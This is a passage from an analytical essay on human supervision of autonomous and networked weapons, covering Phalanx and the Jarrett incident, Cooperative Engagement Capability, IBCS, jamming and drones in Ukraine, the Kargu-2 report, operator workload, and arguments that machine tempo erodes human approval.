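Phalanx has much less time because it is the last defence before a missile hits. Suppose a gun of this kind first detects a missile at 5 kilometres and has to hit it at 1 kilometre, tracking takes 2 seconds, and the shells take another second to arrive. That leaves about 10 seconds to decide for the slow missile and 1.4 seconds for the fast one. Against the fast missile, the crew's important decision is whether to put the gun on automatic before anything appears. They can still halt it afterwards, but if they take 2 seconds to react, a gun that fires 50 rounds a second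 will have fired 100.

Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, uses software to calculate where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for empty ground. A rocket aimed at a town near the border can land in about 15 seconds. The radar and the interceptor need part of that time, so an operator who has to approve the launch has very little left. Whoever decided which places were worth defending has already determined which rockets the operator needs to consider.

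Systems that defend vehicles are the extreme case. Scharre and Horowitz mention the Russian Arena and the French Shark, which fire at rockets about to hit the vehicle carrying them. A rocket travelling 200 metres at 250 metres a second arrives in 0.8 seconds, so nobody can usefully approve or veto the shot. The crew can switch the system on and, after a mistake, switch it off. If soldiers are walking beside the vehicle, the commander has to think about their safety before anyone fires a rocket at it.

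Scharre and Horowitz write that armed forces have used supervised autonomous weapons where it would be "physically impossible" for people to approve every shot and still defend effectively. That is clearly true of the vehicle and of a raid by eight fast missiles, but not of a single slow missile that the ship detects at 25 kilometres. Crews don't know beforehand which attack they will face, so they may choose the automatic mode for the worst one and leave it on for everything else.

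### The Jarrett and the Missouri

Something like this happened on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. According to the Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, American and British warships were shelling an Iraqi-occupied island when Iraqi forces fired an anti-ship missile from the shore. The British destroyer Gloucester shot it down. During the engagement, the battleship Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses radar-guided missiles. The frigate Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a quick burst at the chaff.

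The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. Most had lost their energy and left only dents. One went through a thin bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

Another account, TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, places the accident later that day, after the Gloucester had left. The crew of a different British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. The Missouri launched its chaff against this supposed missile, and the Jarrett's Phalanx, already on automatic, locked on to the chaff.

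If the second account is right, the Jarrett's crew had no need to act quickly. They had given up approving each shot because a real missile might have left them no time, and the gun then fired at a cloud of chaff that no one needed to shoot down. The Department of Defense says that the Phalanx malfunctioned. It may also have worked as its engineers designed it to, if the chaff fit its criteria for a target.

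The automatic mode didn't always cause trouble. During the real missile attack, the Missouri's crew switched the ship's four Phalanxes from standby to automatic, TWZ reports, and none of them fired. Five guns are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, a simple precaution against such accidents would be to have the automatic mode switch itself off after a few minutes unless someone renews it.

### Wiener's warning

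In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, based on a 1959 lecture, Wiener (1960) rejected the idea that people can always interfere with a machine because they built it. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. He argued that people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished. Reacting can also take too long, as when a driver sees a wall but hits it before managing to stop the car.

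Wiener also realised that being able to stop a machine is not enough. He compared its operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who can't stand because their bodies don't tell them what position they are in. The sailors on watch in the Gettysburg could likewise have called for a halt, but they didn't know that the ship's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft wasn't working.

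He advised putting more effort into the instructions. If people can't interrupt a machine because its action is "so fast and irrevocable", they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He thought this would be difficult in war, where engineers would have to train machines on war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what a country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country.

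Naval exercises can go wrong in the same way on a smaller scale. If an exercise rewards a crew for every missile it hits and never includes an airliner, the crew will learn to set very broad criteria for the gun, like those that led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado.

### Whether rules set in advance count as supervision

Air defence crews already make many of their decisions before an engagement. They choose the weapon's mode and the directions in which it may fire, and they can adjust which speeds, heights and headings it treats as threatening. Standing orders then determine whether they may fire at an aircraft they can't identify. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly, and under "weapons tight", only at something they have identified as hostile.

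A good rule can reserve human attention for the cases where it is most useful. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second would leave a window of about 66 seconds on the ship's figures. The crew could therefore let the computer fire by itself only at objects faster than, say, 600 metres a second, and approve every other shot themselves. As long as the radar measured speeds correctly, the computer would never fire at an airliner without human approval, and it could still fire at fast missiles without waiting. But an enemy who learned of the rule could overwhelm the officer by sending many slow missiles.

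Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, argues that human judgement belongs in this kind of preparation. People decide what a weapon is for and when and where to use it, so in Deveraux's view a human is always in the loop. The study treats missile defence as teamwork between humans and machines rather than the use of autonomous weapons. It recommends that the Pentagon certify the people who plan such missions, give them a checklist of restrictions and investigate when something goes wrong.

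American policy is compatible with this. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing a nonexistent requirement for a human in the loop. Work notes that Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a power of veto either.

Deveraux's recommendations are sensible, but the claim that a human is always in the loop is so broad that it is true even of a landmine. The Defense Science Board's claim that people supervise every system has the same fault.

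Kate Devitt, who proposed the advance control directive, argues in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to arrive and on what might change in the meantime. An expert archer who waits for the wind to drop controls the shot. If the arrow had stabilisers that kept returning it to its programmed path, Devitt writes, no human would be controlling it, but it would still be following human intent. A gun that correctly applies its crew's rules is in much the same position, following their intent without being under their control.

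So rules set in advance seem to be a form of command, but not of supervision. Unlike a supervisor, someone who wrote a rule yesterday can't respond to something unexpected about a particular target, such as an airliner that has strayed off course, however good the rule is.

The difference becomes small if the crew revise their rules every few minutes, because little can change in between. But crews can be wrong about what has changed. Before the Gettysburg fired, people on board believed all the friendly aircraft had landed.

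Regulations allow for changing circumstances too, but they often assume that somebody has time to respond. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires testing to show that a weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator. An operator asked in a one-second window has no time to answer. The weapon can always stop instead, but a ship under attack may then be hit.

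*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the Pentagon's National Defense University, sets a stricter standard, requiring that the means of intervention be "functionally immediate" and that warnings come early enough for people to respond before any harm occurs. No officer could meet this standard for each shot against eight fast missiles. A navy could come closer by warning the crew earlier. For instance, when the crew switched the gun to automatic, the screen could list every nearby aircraft that already fitted the gun's criteria, while there was still time to intervene.

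### Whether speed changes a weapon's autonomy

Supporters of the joint view can make a strong case from these figures, because speed alone seems to turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one. The weapon, the officer and the setting stay the same, and only the incoming missiles differ. An officer with a veto and a median decision time of 10 seconds is almost always in time against the slow missile but almost never against eight fast ones. In the second case, the weapon selects and engages targets as it would with no officer present.

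Speed makes a weapon autonomous only on the veto setting, where it fires unless the officer stops it. If the weapon needs approval and the officer is too slow to give it, the weapon doesn't fire and is useless. It starts to fire by itself only after somebody switches it to the veto setting. The crew may do this because they fear a fast attack, but they usually do it before the attack, when they have time to think.

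Defenders of the machine view can also return to the comparison with a packed glass. A little straw may protect a glass from a short fall but not from a long one. The longer fall reveals the glass's fragility without increasing it, just as a fast missile reveals what the gun would always have done without an officer quick enough to stop it. The Jarrett's accident fits this view well, particularly on the second account. No missile was coming, and the important facts were that the gun could fire by itself and that its crew had let it.

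A captain can't tell from the gun's capabilities alone when the officer's veto will stop working. Two ships may have identical weapons and equally good officers, but if one detects missiles at 50 kilometres and the other at 25, the first officer has 36 seconds against a fast missile and the second has 8. The machine view can account for this difference by counting the radar as part of the weapon system, but it can't account for the missile's speed that way, because the missile belongs to the enemy.

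On the joint view, then, an enemy can make a navy's guns more autonomous by buying faster missiles. Faster missiles don't change the guns' self-sufficiency, but they make the guns more self-directed, because the officer no longer has time to direct the guns. Similarly, an enemy can make a town more vulnerable by buying bigger cannon, even though the town's walls stay the same.

Anyone who takes the joint view still has to specify the period they mean. Each shot at a fast missile may be unsupervised even though the officer supervises the defence as a whole, because an officer who can stop the gun within 30 seconds has some control over a raid that lasts ten minutes. How useful that control is depends on how much harm the first mistake does. A halt after the first burst would have been soon enough for the Missouri, which needed some repairs to a bulkhead, but it would be too late for the people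 on an airliner hit by the first shot.

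## Who controls the weapon when sensors and launchers are networked

The ship's gun discussed so far has its radar, computer, barrel and off switch on one ship. Many weapons now fire using data from elsewhere. The radar that finds the target may be on an aircraft, the crew of another ship may have set the rule that labels the target hostile, and the officer who orders the shot may not see the target on their own ship's radar.

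### Firing on another ship's radar

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) lets a ship shoot at something that only another ship or an aircraft can detect. Engineers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory conceived it in the early 1970s, and their article *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995) explains how it works:

1. The ships' computers line up their radars by comparing objects that several of them can see. An error of 0.1 degrees in a radar's alignment would misplace an aircraft 50 kilometres away by 87 metres.
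2. Each ship sends the others its radar measurements as they come in, without first turning them into tracks.
3. Every ship's computer merges all the measurements of an object into a single track.
4. The computers label each track using rules about its speed, its position relative to borders and airways, and its replies to electronic challenges.
5. A ship fires a missile, and its computer steers the missile towards the target with updates from the other ship's radar.

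Engineers call the third step fusion. For two independent measurements x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the simplest way to merge them is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

A radar with a typical error of 50 metres counts four times as much as one with an error of 100 metres, and the merged position has an error of about 45 metres, less than either. CEC uses a more elaborate method that also allows for the target's movement. All the ships do the same calculation with the same data, so they all get the same picture.

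Identical pictures can also spread mistakes. An operator on one ship can enter the identification rules for the whole network, and every other ship's computer then applies them. If those rules were as broad as the ones that led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, every ship would show the same wrong symbol. A captain who called a neighbouring ship to check would get the same wrong answer, because both ships' computers had applied the same rules.

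The laboratory describes firing on another ship's data as "essentially transparent" to operators, who work much as they do with their own radar. This spares them effort, but an officer could order a shot without noticing that the data came from another ship. The officer can check this on a display that shows which sensors contributed to each track.

The Navy first fired missiles this way in June 1994, near Puerto Rico. One cruiser ordered an attack on a target drone, and the other cruiser's radar immediately began to update the track more often, without a separate order from its own crew. The first target was easy because it flew high. In the harder tests that followed, the missiles came close enough to destroy the target in almost all cases.

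Zinger and Krill's *Mountain Top* describes a more demanding series of tests in Hawaii in early 1996. The radars were too heavy for an aircraft, so engineers put them 3,800 feet up a mountain. A target drone flew 80 nautical miles out, turned and came back low over the sea, below the horizon of the cruiser Lake Erie. A search radar on the mountain found it. When the ship ordered an attack, CEC automatically pointed a second, more precise radar on the mountain at the drone. The ship launched a missile and steered it with that radar's data. For the last stretch, the same radar lit up the drone with a beam, and the missile homed in on the reflection.

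The missiles intercepted all three drones, one with a direct hit, at ranges far beyond what the ship could have managed alone. In the third test, the precise radar couldn't detect the drone at first. The ship's operator received a warning and had to order the attack again.

A person on the ship started each attack but relied entirely on evidence from the mountain. The missile also needed the mountain's beam until impact, so somebody there could presumably have ended the attack by switching off the beam. The power to start an attack and the power to stop it can therefore be in different places.

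Zinger and Krill worked for the laboratory that developed CEC, and three shots are a small sample. *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, a 2024 assessment by the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, found too little data to judge how effective CEC was on three types of ship, 19 years after the Navy had declared the system fully operational. In a December 2023 test, another unit's equipment failed, so the testers couldn't evaluate how well CEC shared data, which is its purpose.

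### Any sensor, best weapon

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects radars and launchers on land. *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (Williams, 2026) describes its principle as "any sensor, best weapon". Software merges data from all the radars and works out which weapon suits each threat, partly to save the most advanced interceptors for the hardest targets.

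Suppose the Army has to match two interceptors, one expensive and one cheap, to an approaching drone and cruise missile. The expensive one stops either threat 90% of the time. The cheap one stops the drone 80% of the time and the missile 20% of the time. The best plan sends the expensive interceptor at the missile and the cheap one at the drone, stopping 1.7 threats on average, against 1.1 for the reverse. An officer who saw only the drone might object that a better weapon was available, but refusing that pairing would upset the rest of the plan. The officer therefore has to see all the shots to sensibly approve any of them, and in a large raid there may be dozens.

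Tests of the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) have gone well. Pierce (2025) reports in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* that on 2 October 2025 soldiers in New Mexico destroyed two manoeuvring cruise missiles, each with the first interceptor fired at it. CSIS's *In IBCS Test, Patriot, F-35s Intercept Cruise Missile Target* describes an earlier test in which Patriot interceptors hit their targets using data from two Army radars, two F-35 fighters and a Marine Corps radar, although one target carried a jammer. ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025) gives the manufacturer's count of 32 successes in 32 flight tests since 2015.

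That record is good but leaves room for doubt. A system that failed 9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 32 tests in a row, and real attacks can differ from the tests. DOT&E has classified its findings on IBCS's effectiveness. In *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, it judged a 2023 series of tests inadequate for assessing effectiveness because the simulations of a new radar weren't ready.

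The Army has also had trouble testing the parts together. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Army planned to test its new Sentinel A4 radar separately from the main launcher the radar is supposed to support. The launcher's test would start six weeks later at the same site. A combined test would have delayed the decision to put the radar into full production. Separate tests can show that the radar tracks and the launcher fires, but not whether soldiers notice when the radar sends the launcher a bad track.

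It isn't entirely clear how much IBCS leaves to soldiers. DOT&E says soldiers monitor and direct engagements from operations centres. Williams describes a prototype function that traces an enemy missile back to its launch point and sends the location to other weapons "for automated engagement or rapid-human decision". The same network can support both of these very different arrangements.

### One person and four nodes

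The choice is easier to examine in a smaller, imaginary network. A drone with a camera searches for tanks. A server merges its reports with those of a ground radar and keeps a list of targets. An unmanned launcher picks whichever tank on the list its munition can reach soonest, and fires. The munition flies to the tank's position, receives updates from the server on the way and hits the vehicle it finds there. The army can spare only one person to supervise the whole network.

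| Person's place | What they see | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Video of each vehicle | Choose which vehicles go on the list | Withdraw a vehicle once it is listed |
| Server | Symbols from every sensor | Strike vehicles off the list, and divert the munition while the link works | See the vehicle itself |
| Launcher | Coordinates | Refuse to fire | Tell what is at the coordinates |
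| Munition | Video in the last seconds of flight | Turn the munition away | Choose what to send it after |

If the drone mistakes a bus for a tank, the person watching its video has the best chance of noticing. The person at the server would notice only if the radar data looked wrong. The person at the launcher has to press a button for every shot, so an official could truthfully say that a human approves each attack. But that person sees only coordinates, which look the same for a bus as for a tank. The person at the munition might recognise the bus, but would have only a few seconds to act.

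If a person at the server can remove vehicles from the target list, whether the weapon is autonomous depends on how much of the system is being judged. The munition alone is not autonomous, because it goes to a position it received from outside, much as a satellite-guided bomb does. The launcher and munition together are fully autonomous, because they pick a target from the list and attack it with nobody on board, which puts the human out of the loop at that level. The network as a whole is autonomous under supervision, because it selects and engages targets by itself but the person can intervene, which puts the human on the loop.

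If the person is moved to the drone and chooses every target, the network now has a human in the loop, although the launcher and munition have not changed. On the machine view, the launcher is equally autonomous in both arrangements because it can work through any list of targets it receives.

### When the link fails

A supervisor at the server can divert the munition only by radio, which an enemy can jam. The munition's designers have to decide in advance whether it will then crash harmlessly, carry on towards the vehicle it was already attacking, or look for another vehicle.

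If the weapon keeps operating when jammed, it has lost its supervisor without any change to its code. The same happens when an officer leaves a ship's gun, except that here the enemy has removed the supervisor.

When jamming cuts a munition's link to its operator, continuing towards a vehicle that a person has already chosen is very different from searching for a new one. In the first case, nobody can supervise the munition any longer, but a person still selected its target, as with a fighter pilot's missile that nobody can recall. In the second, the munition also selects the target. People who talk about drones "going autonomous" under jamming often mean only the first, though the phrase suggests the second.

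Long flights make the problem worse. If jamming breaks a link at random, on average once every ten minutes, and the link stays broken, the supervisor has a 90% chance of still being in contact after a one-minute flight but only a 5% chance after half an hour. With a single link like this, the supervisor of a weapon that loiters for hours can typically supervise only its first few minutes. CEC and IBCS can both route data around a broken connection, which helps if one relay fails but less if a jammer covers the whole area.

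Jamming can block a veto, and the weapon attacks unless it receives one. Designers could instead have the munition abort unless it regularly receives a signal confirming that someone is still watching. The enemy could then stop every munition with a jammer, so armies at war have a strong reason not to do this.

### Drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam radio links heavily, and small attack drones often lose contact in the last few hundred metres. One remedy is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, software tracks it, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way even if the pilot loses the video feed.

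Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones for each hit without the software and between one and two with it. These figures come from the war rather than controlled trials, so better pilots or easier targets may explain part of the gain. But an improvement of that size would explain why the equipment has spread. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

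With this kind of guidance, a person still selects the target but loses the chance to reconsider. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to arrive, which is long enough for soldiers to climb out of a vehicle with their hands up.

Both armies also keep pilots in control despite jamming by connecting some drones to them with a thin glass fibre, many kilometres long, that carries the video and the pilot's commands. Radio jammers can't affect the fibre, so the pilot can turn the drone away until impact. The fibre can snag or break, and it limits where the drone can go. Still, its success suggests that armies can respond to jamming without removing the supervisor.

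There is less evidence of drones that find new targets after losing contact. Bondar concluded in early 2025 that Ukraine had not yet fielded fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's summer 2026 account of Russia's V2U relied on reports of the drone's capabilities, which don't show how often Russian forces have let it choose targets.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim about autonomous weapons has a similar gap in its evidence. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that, during fighting in Libya the year before, drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. The panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

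The panel described what the weapons were programmed to do, but it didn't describe a particular attack without an operator or say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. It also wrote that the convoys were "remotely engaged", which suggests that operators were involved. News outlets around the world nevertheless reported that a robot might have killed people on its own initiative for the first time. The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said that the drone can't select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button.

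The panel and STM disagree about what the drone can do, and engineers could in principle settle that by examining its software. But that wouldn't show which mode the drone was in when it was used in Libya. A drone with both modes leaves the same wreckage whether or not an operator was watching, so nobody can tell which mode it was in without records of the radio link. On the machine view, the mode is a detail about how people used the weapon, but a journalist can't determine whether a machine chose to kill someone without knowing it.

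### One person and many weapons

A supervisor can also lose control with every link working, simply by having too many weapons to watch. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed a formula in the early 2000s for the number of robots one person can manage:

N = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long that attention takes. One person can manage NT/IT + 1 robots. If each munition needs 10 seconds of attention after every two minutes alone, one person can manage 13. If checking a target properly takes a minute, the number falls to three.

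Real operators can manage fewer munitions than this. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell calculated in 2008 that allowing for the time vehicles spend waiting for their operator cuts the predicted number by up to 67%, mostly because operators lose track of what is going on. A cut of 67% would reduce the 13 munitions to about four. In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, 42 members of the US Navy redirected simulated missiles in flight and performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12.

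In 2021 exercises run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person commanded a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots in a mock town. Julie Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload and found that it often rose above the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time.

These results are consistent, because "managing" means something different in each. The sailors decided where individual missiles should go. The swarm's commander gave orders to groups, such as to surround a building, and left the rest to software. Nobody in the exercise had to approve 100 separate attacks. One person can therefore command 100 weapons, but probably can't choose a target for each.

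Practice in Ukraine has been more modest. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025), in the Wall Street Journal, described software from the company Swarmer that Ukrainian forces had used more than 100 times. A typical group had three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. People chose the target, and the drones coordinated with one another to set when each would strike. The group needed a crew of three instead of nine, which was still one person per drone.

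The side using a drone swarm can often choose how long to take over a decision to attack, while the crew of a ship under attack must respond before the missile arrives. If 20 drones each find a possible target at once and the operator takes 10 seconds over each, the last drone waits more than three minutes. A drone with half an hour of battery can usually circle for that long, so designers who let the drones attack without waiting have often chosen speed over supervision when supervision was possible.

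Swarms also make it harder to say which machine selects a target. In one common method, each drone calculates how quickly it could reach each target, the drones exchange these figures, and the drone that can reach a target soonest attacks it. If one drone is removed, the others may attack different targets. Someone who examined only one drone's software could learn the rule, but not which target the drone attacked or why.

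### Ernst's argument about networks

Christoph Ernst, a media scholar at the University of Bonn, argues in a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025), that people have been looking for autonomy in the wrong place. He compares how armed forces and companies imagined future weapons around 2000 and around 2020.

In the earlier period, American planners promoted "network-centric warfare", in which a network connected sensors, commanders and weapons so that people would have better information and decide faster. In the later period, planners have imagined "combat clouds" in which AI processes the information and crewed and uncrewed machines fight together. Ernst's main example is the Future Combat Air System, which would combine a piloted fighter with a swarm of drones. Germany, France and Spain set out to develop it at an estimated cost of 100 billion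 euros.

Ernst concludes that in these plans autonomy is "a network effect". The same software would identify targets and recommend actions for both piloted fighters and drones, even though only the fighters seem to be under human control. He therefore wants analysts to look for autonomy in the network before they look for it in the individual drone or missile. In his view, the growing influence of automated systems on what people do in war matters more than the danger that machines might kill without human control.

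Ernst found this picture in brochures, websites and news reports. One group of German defence companies describes a highly automated network that detects, tracks and attacks enemy air defences, and adds that humans "must be integrated" into the decisions. Ernst thinks the companies included that sentence almost by reflex. He may be right, but promotional material is evidence of what companies want to sell and doesn't establish that such a network exists. In the 1996 tests of CEC, a person still had to order each shot.

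The claim about piloted aircraft is stronger because it doesn't depend on future technology. A pilot who attacks whatever the network marks as hostile is in much the same position as the person at the launcher in the four-node example. If the officers' account is right, the people who approved Lavender's targets were in that position too.

The idea of an autonomous network is vaguer. A network that includes its commanders can't be free of their direction. If Ernst means only the equipment, he is treating autonomy as a property of machines alone, with the equipment as the machine. He could answer that the equipment increasingly determines what the commanders know, so including them makes little difference. Whether that is true will vary between networks, so each would have to be checked.

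### Where to draw the boundary

If the answer depends on what counts as the weapon, people can define the weapon to get the answer they want. In the four-node example, a manufacturer could point to the munition and deny that it is autonomous, while a campaigner could point to the launcher and say that it is. A ministry could count the entire army as part of the weapon and name a colonel at headquarters who had the authority to call off the attack. The Geneva description of components "operating together" doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't specify how far the combination extends. Scholars who hold the distributed view would add that networks have no natural boundary.

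One reply is that the boundary should depend on who can stop the attack. The unsupervised part then runs from the last moment when someone on the attacking side could have prevented the impact until the impact itself, regardless of which vehicles the machines are on. If the only person is at the drone and can't withdraw a target, the unsupervised part includes the server, the launcher and the munition. If the person is at the server and the link works, it covers only the last seconds of flight. If the enemy jams the link, it begins at launch.

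This makes it harder to choose a convenient answer, because the colonel counts only if he could have learned of this attack and reached someone in time, and investigators can check both.

The test has a serious gap, though, because being able to stop an attack isn't the same as choosing its target. A fighter pilot who picks out an aircraft and fires a missile that nobody can recall would do badly on it, while an operator who watches a drone hunt for people and never objects would do well. Anyone using the test also has to ask who chose the target and what they knew about it.

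It can also rate a network as better controlled because more people can stop an attack. In Hawaii, people on the ship and people on the mountain could each have stopped the attack. Having two people who can do so is safer than having one if both are watching, but each may assume that the other would object.

A certificate can't usefully rely on a boundary that moves whenever someone switches on a jammer, but testers can still certify what the network does in the worst case. The example has three links, from the drone to the server, from the server to the launcher and from the server to the munition. Each can work or fail, so testers could try all eight combinations and record who can stop an attack in each. Larger networks have far too many combinations to test, so testers would have to concentrate on the links that carry an order to stop.

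After an attack, investigators would need to know when each link was working and who received what data. CEC's engineers could reconstruct their first intercept in Hawaii from recorded data, including which radar was guiding the missile. A small drone could keep a simpler log and transmit it until impact or until the link failed. The last entry received would show when the operator lost contact, which nobody has been able to establish for the Kargu-2.

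## Whether machine tempo forces the automation of whole platforms

A ship's gun has an automatic mode because a missile may arrive before the crew can decide anything. Some military writers apply the same reasoning to whole platforms (the aircraft, ships and vehicles that carry weapons) and even to headquarters. They argue that if one side's machines can find and attack targets within seconds, the other side must remove people from its own attacks or lose. If they are right, the joint view describes a temporary arrangement, because competition will keep shrinking the human part.

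### Too fast for people

The argument usually starts with John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. On the common reading, the side that completes the loop faster wins because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, concludes that human loops are vulnerable and digital ones are "fast and flexible".

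In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's journal, Adams (2001) predicted that coming weapons would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct. Adams expected people to keep deciding where and when to fight, but to depend on automated information even for those decisions.

John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, later called this idea "hyperwar". C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) summarised their article "On Hyperwar". In an extract from a book on hyperwar, Husain and Allen define it as conflict in which human decisions are "almost entirely absent" from Boyd's loop, so that each cycle takes almost no time. They argue that people tire and can attend to only so much, whereas an army can copy software cheaply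 and get a practically infinite supply of decisions. Machines could also gather a large force at one point, strike and scatter before the enemy could bring up reinforcements. Husain had a commercial interest in such software, and the extract contains no measurements. But the point about massing forces is serious, because a small force that is always strongest where the fighting happens can beat a larger one.

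Some Chinese officers have reached a similar conclusion. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) reported that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected a battlefield "singularity", the point at which human thought can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) found that the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had influenced the PLA's thinking about AI more than any war had. The PLA held high-level seminars on what the victory meant for command. Unlike commanders in war, however, Go players see the whole board, take turns and don't have to supply their pieces with fuel.

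Kania also found Chinese warnings that AI is not "all powerful", and found no settled theory of how to use it. According to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, many theorists expect the advantage to go to the side that better combines human creativity with machine calculation, which is closer to the joint view than to hyperwar.

### How approval becomes the slowest step

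A simple model shows why an army that builds faster machines may come to see the person as the problem. Suppose an attack cycle, from detecting a target to firing at it, takes 100 seconds, and a person spends 20 of them approving the target. If machines do the remaining steps s times as fast, the cycle takes

C = 20 + 80/s

seconds. Computer engineers will recognise Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate.

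| Speed of the machine steps | Cycle with approval | Approval's share | Cycle without approval | Gain in pace from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at first | 100 s | 20% | 80 s | 1.25 times |
| 10 times faster | 28 s | 71% | 8 s | 3.5 times |
| 100 times faster | 20.8 s | 96% | 0.8 s | 26 times |

The person does the same job in every row. At first, removing the approval step would make the cycle only a quarter faster, and few commanders would think that worth the risk. Once the machines are ten times faster, removing it would make the cycle 3.5 times as fast. If approval stays, faster machines can never make the cycle more than five times as fast as it was at the start, so the person's approval becomes the next step to remove.

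Competition makes this worse. Suppose two such forces attack each other, and each attack has a 50% chance of disabling the other side. The force without human approval attacks after 8, 16 and 24 seconds. The force that keeps approval first attacks after 28 seconds, and has only a one-in-eight chance of surviving that long. If both drop approval, neither gains an advantage, and nobody checks the targets. Both would be better off if both kept approval, but neither can see whether the other has kept it, so each has a reason to assume the other has dropped it.

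### Dogfights in a simulator and in the air

Predictions of unmanned forces have a poor record. In 2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee set goals for a third of American deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within 15. The armed forces missed both. *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr 2015) points out that analysts had written off human fighters before. Still, the technology has improved greatly since then, and speed of reaction should matter most in a close fight between aircraft.

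In August 2020 DARPA held a contest in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The conditions favoured the program because it received exact data on the position of both aircraft, which real sensors seldom supply, and the only weapon was the gun. The program often flew straight at the pilot and fired at close range, which training rules forbid because of the danger of collision.

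The result is good evidence that software can manoeuvre and aim faster than a very good pilot. The simulation did not test whether software can choose targets, because the only other aircraft in it was always the enemy.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 rebuilt for experiments. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined 1,200 miles an hour. Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over at any time but didn't need to during the dogfights. Engineers changed over 100,000 lines of software across 21 flights. DARPA hasn't published who won. The X-62A remains a test aircraft. A follow-on DARPA programme has turned to fights beyond visual range, where identifying the target is a much larger part of the problem.

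Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in May 2024 and said afterwards that there would always be human oversight when weapons were used. That is a promise about policy, and automating flight does not make it hard to keep. A person can select one hostile aircraft and authorise an attack on it before the dogfight starts, and software can then do all the flying and fire the weapon. The person's 20 seconds are spent before the dogfight, when there is time, so they don't slow the manoeuvring. The person has selected the target and the machine engages it, much as when a fighter pilot fires a homing missile, except that the machine is a whole aircraft and returns afterwards.

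The division of labour fails if several similar aircraft weave around one another and the software loses track of which one the person chose. The software must then break off, ask the person to choose again, or choose one itself. The pace of the fight pushes the machine into selecting a target only in the last case.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside piloted fighters. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), Anduril's Fury fired a missile in July 2026 and General Atomics' Vengeance fired one in November. Both shot at digital targets over the Mojave Desert, so the tests were mostly about releasing a missile safely. Both aircraft were due to join an exercise in December. When the Air Force awarded production contracts in June, it wanted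 more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September, Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026) reported a plan for at least 500 by 2032, with another 500 new drones to succeed the MQ-9 Reaper.

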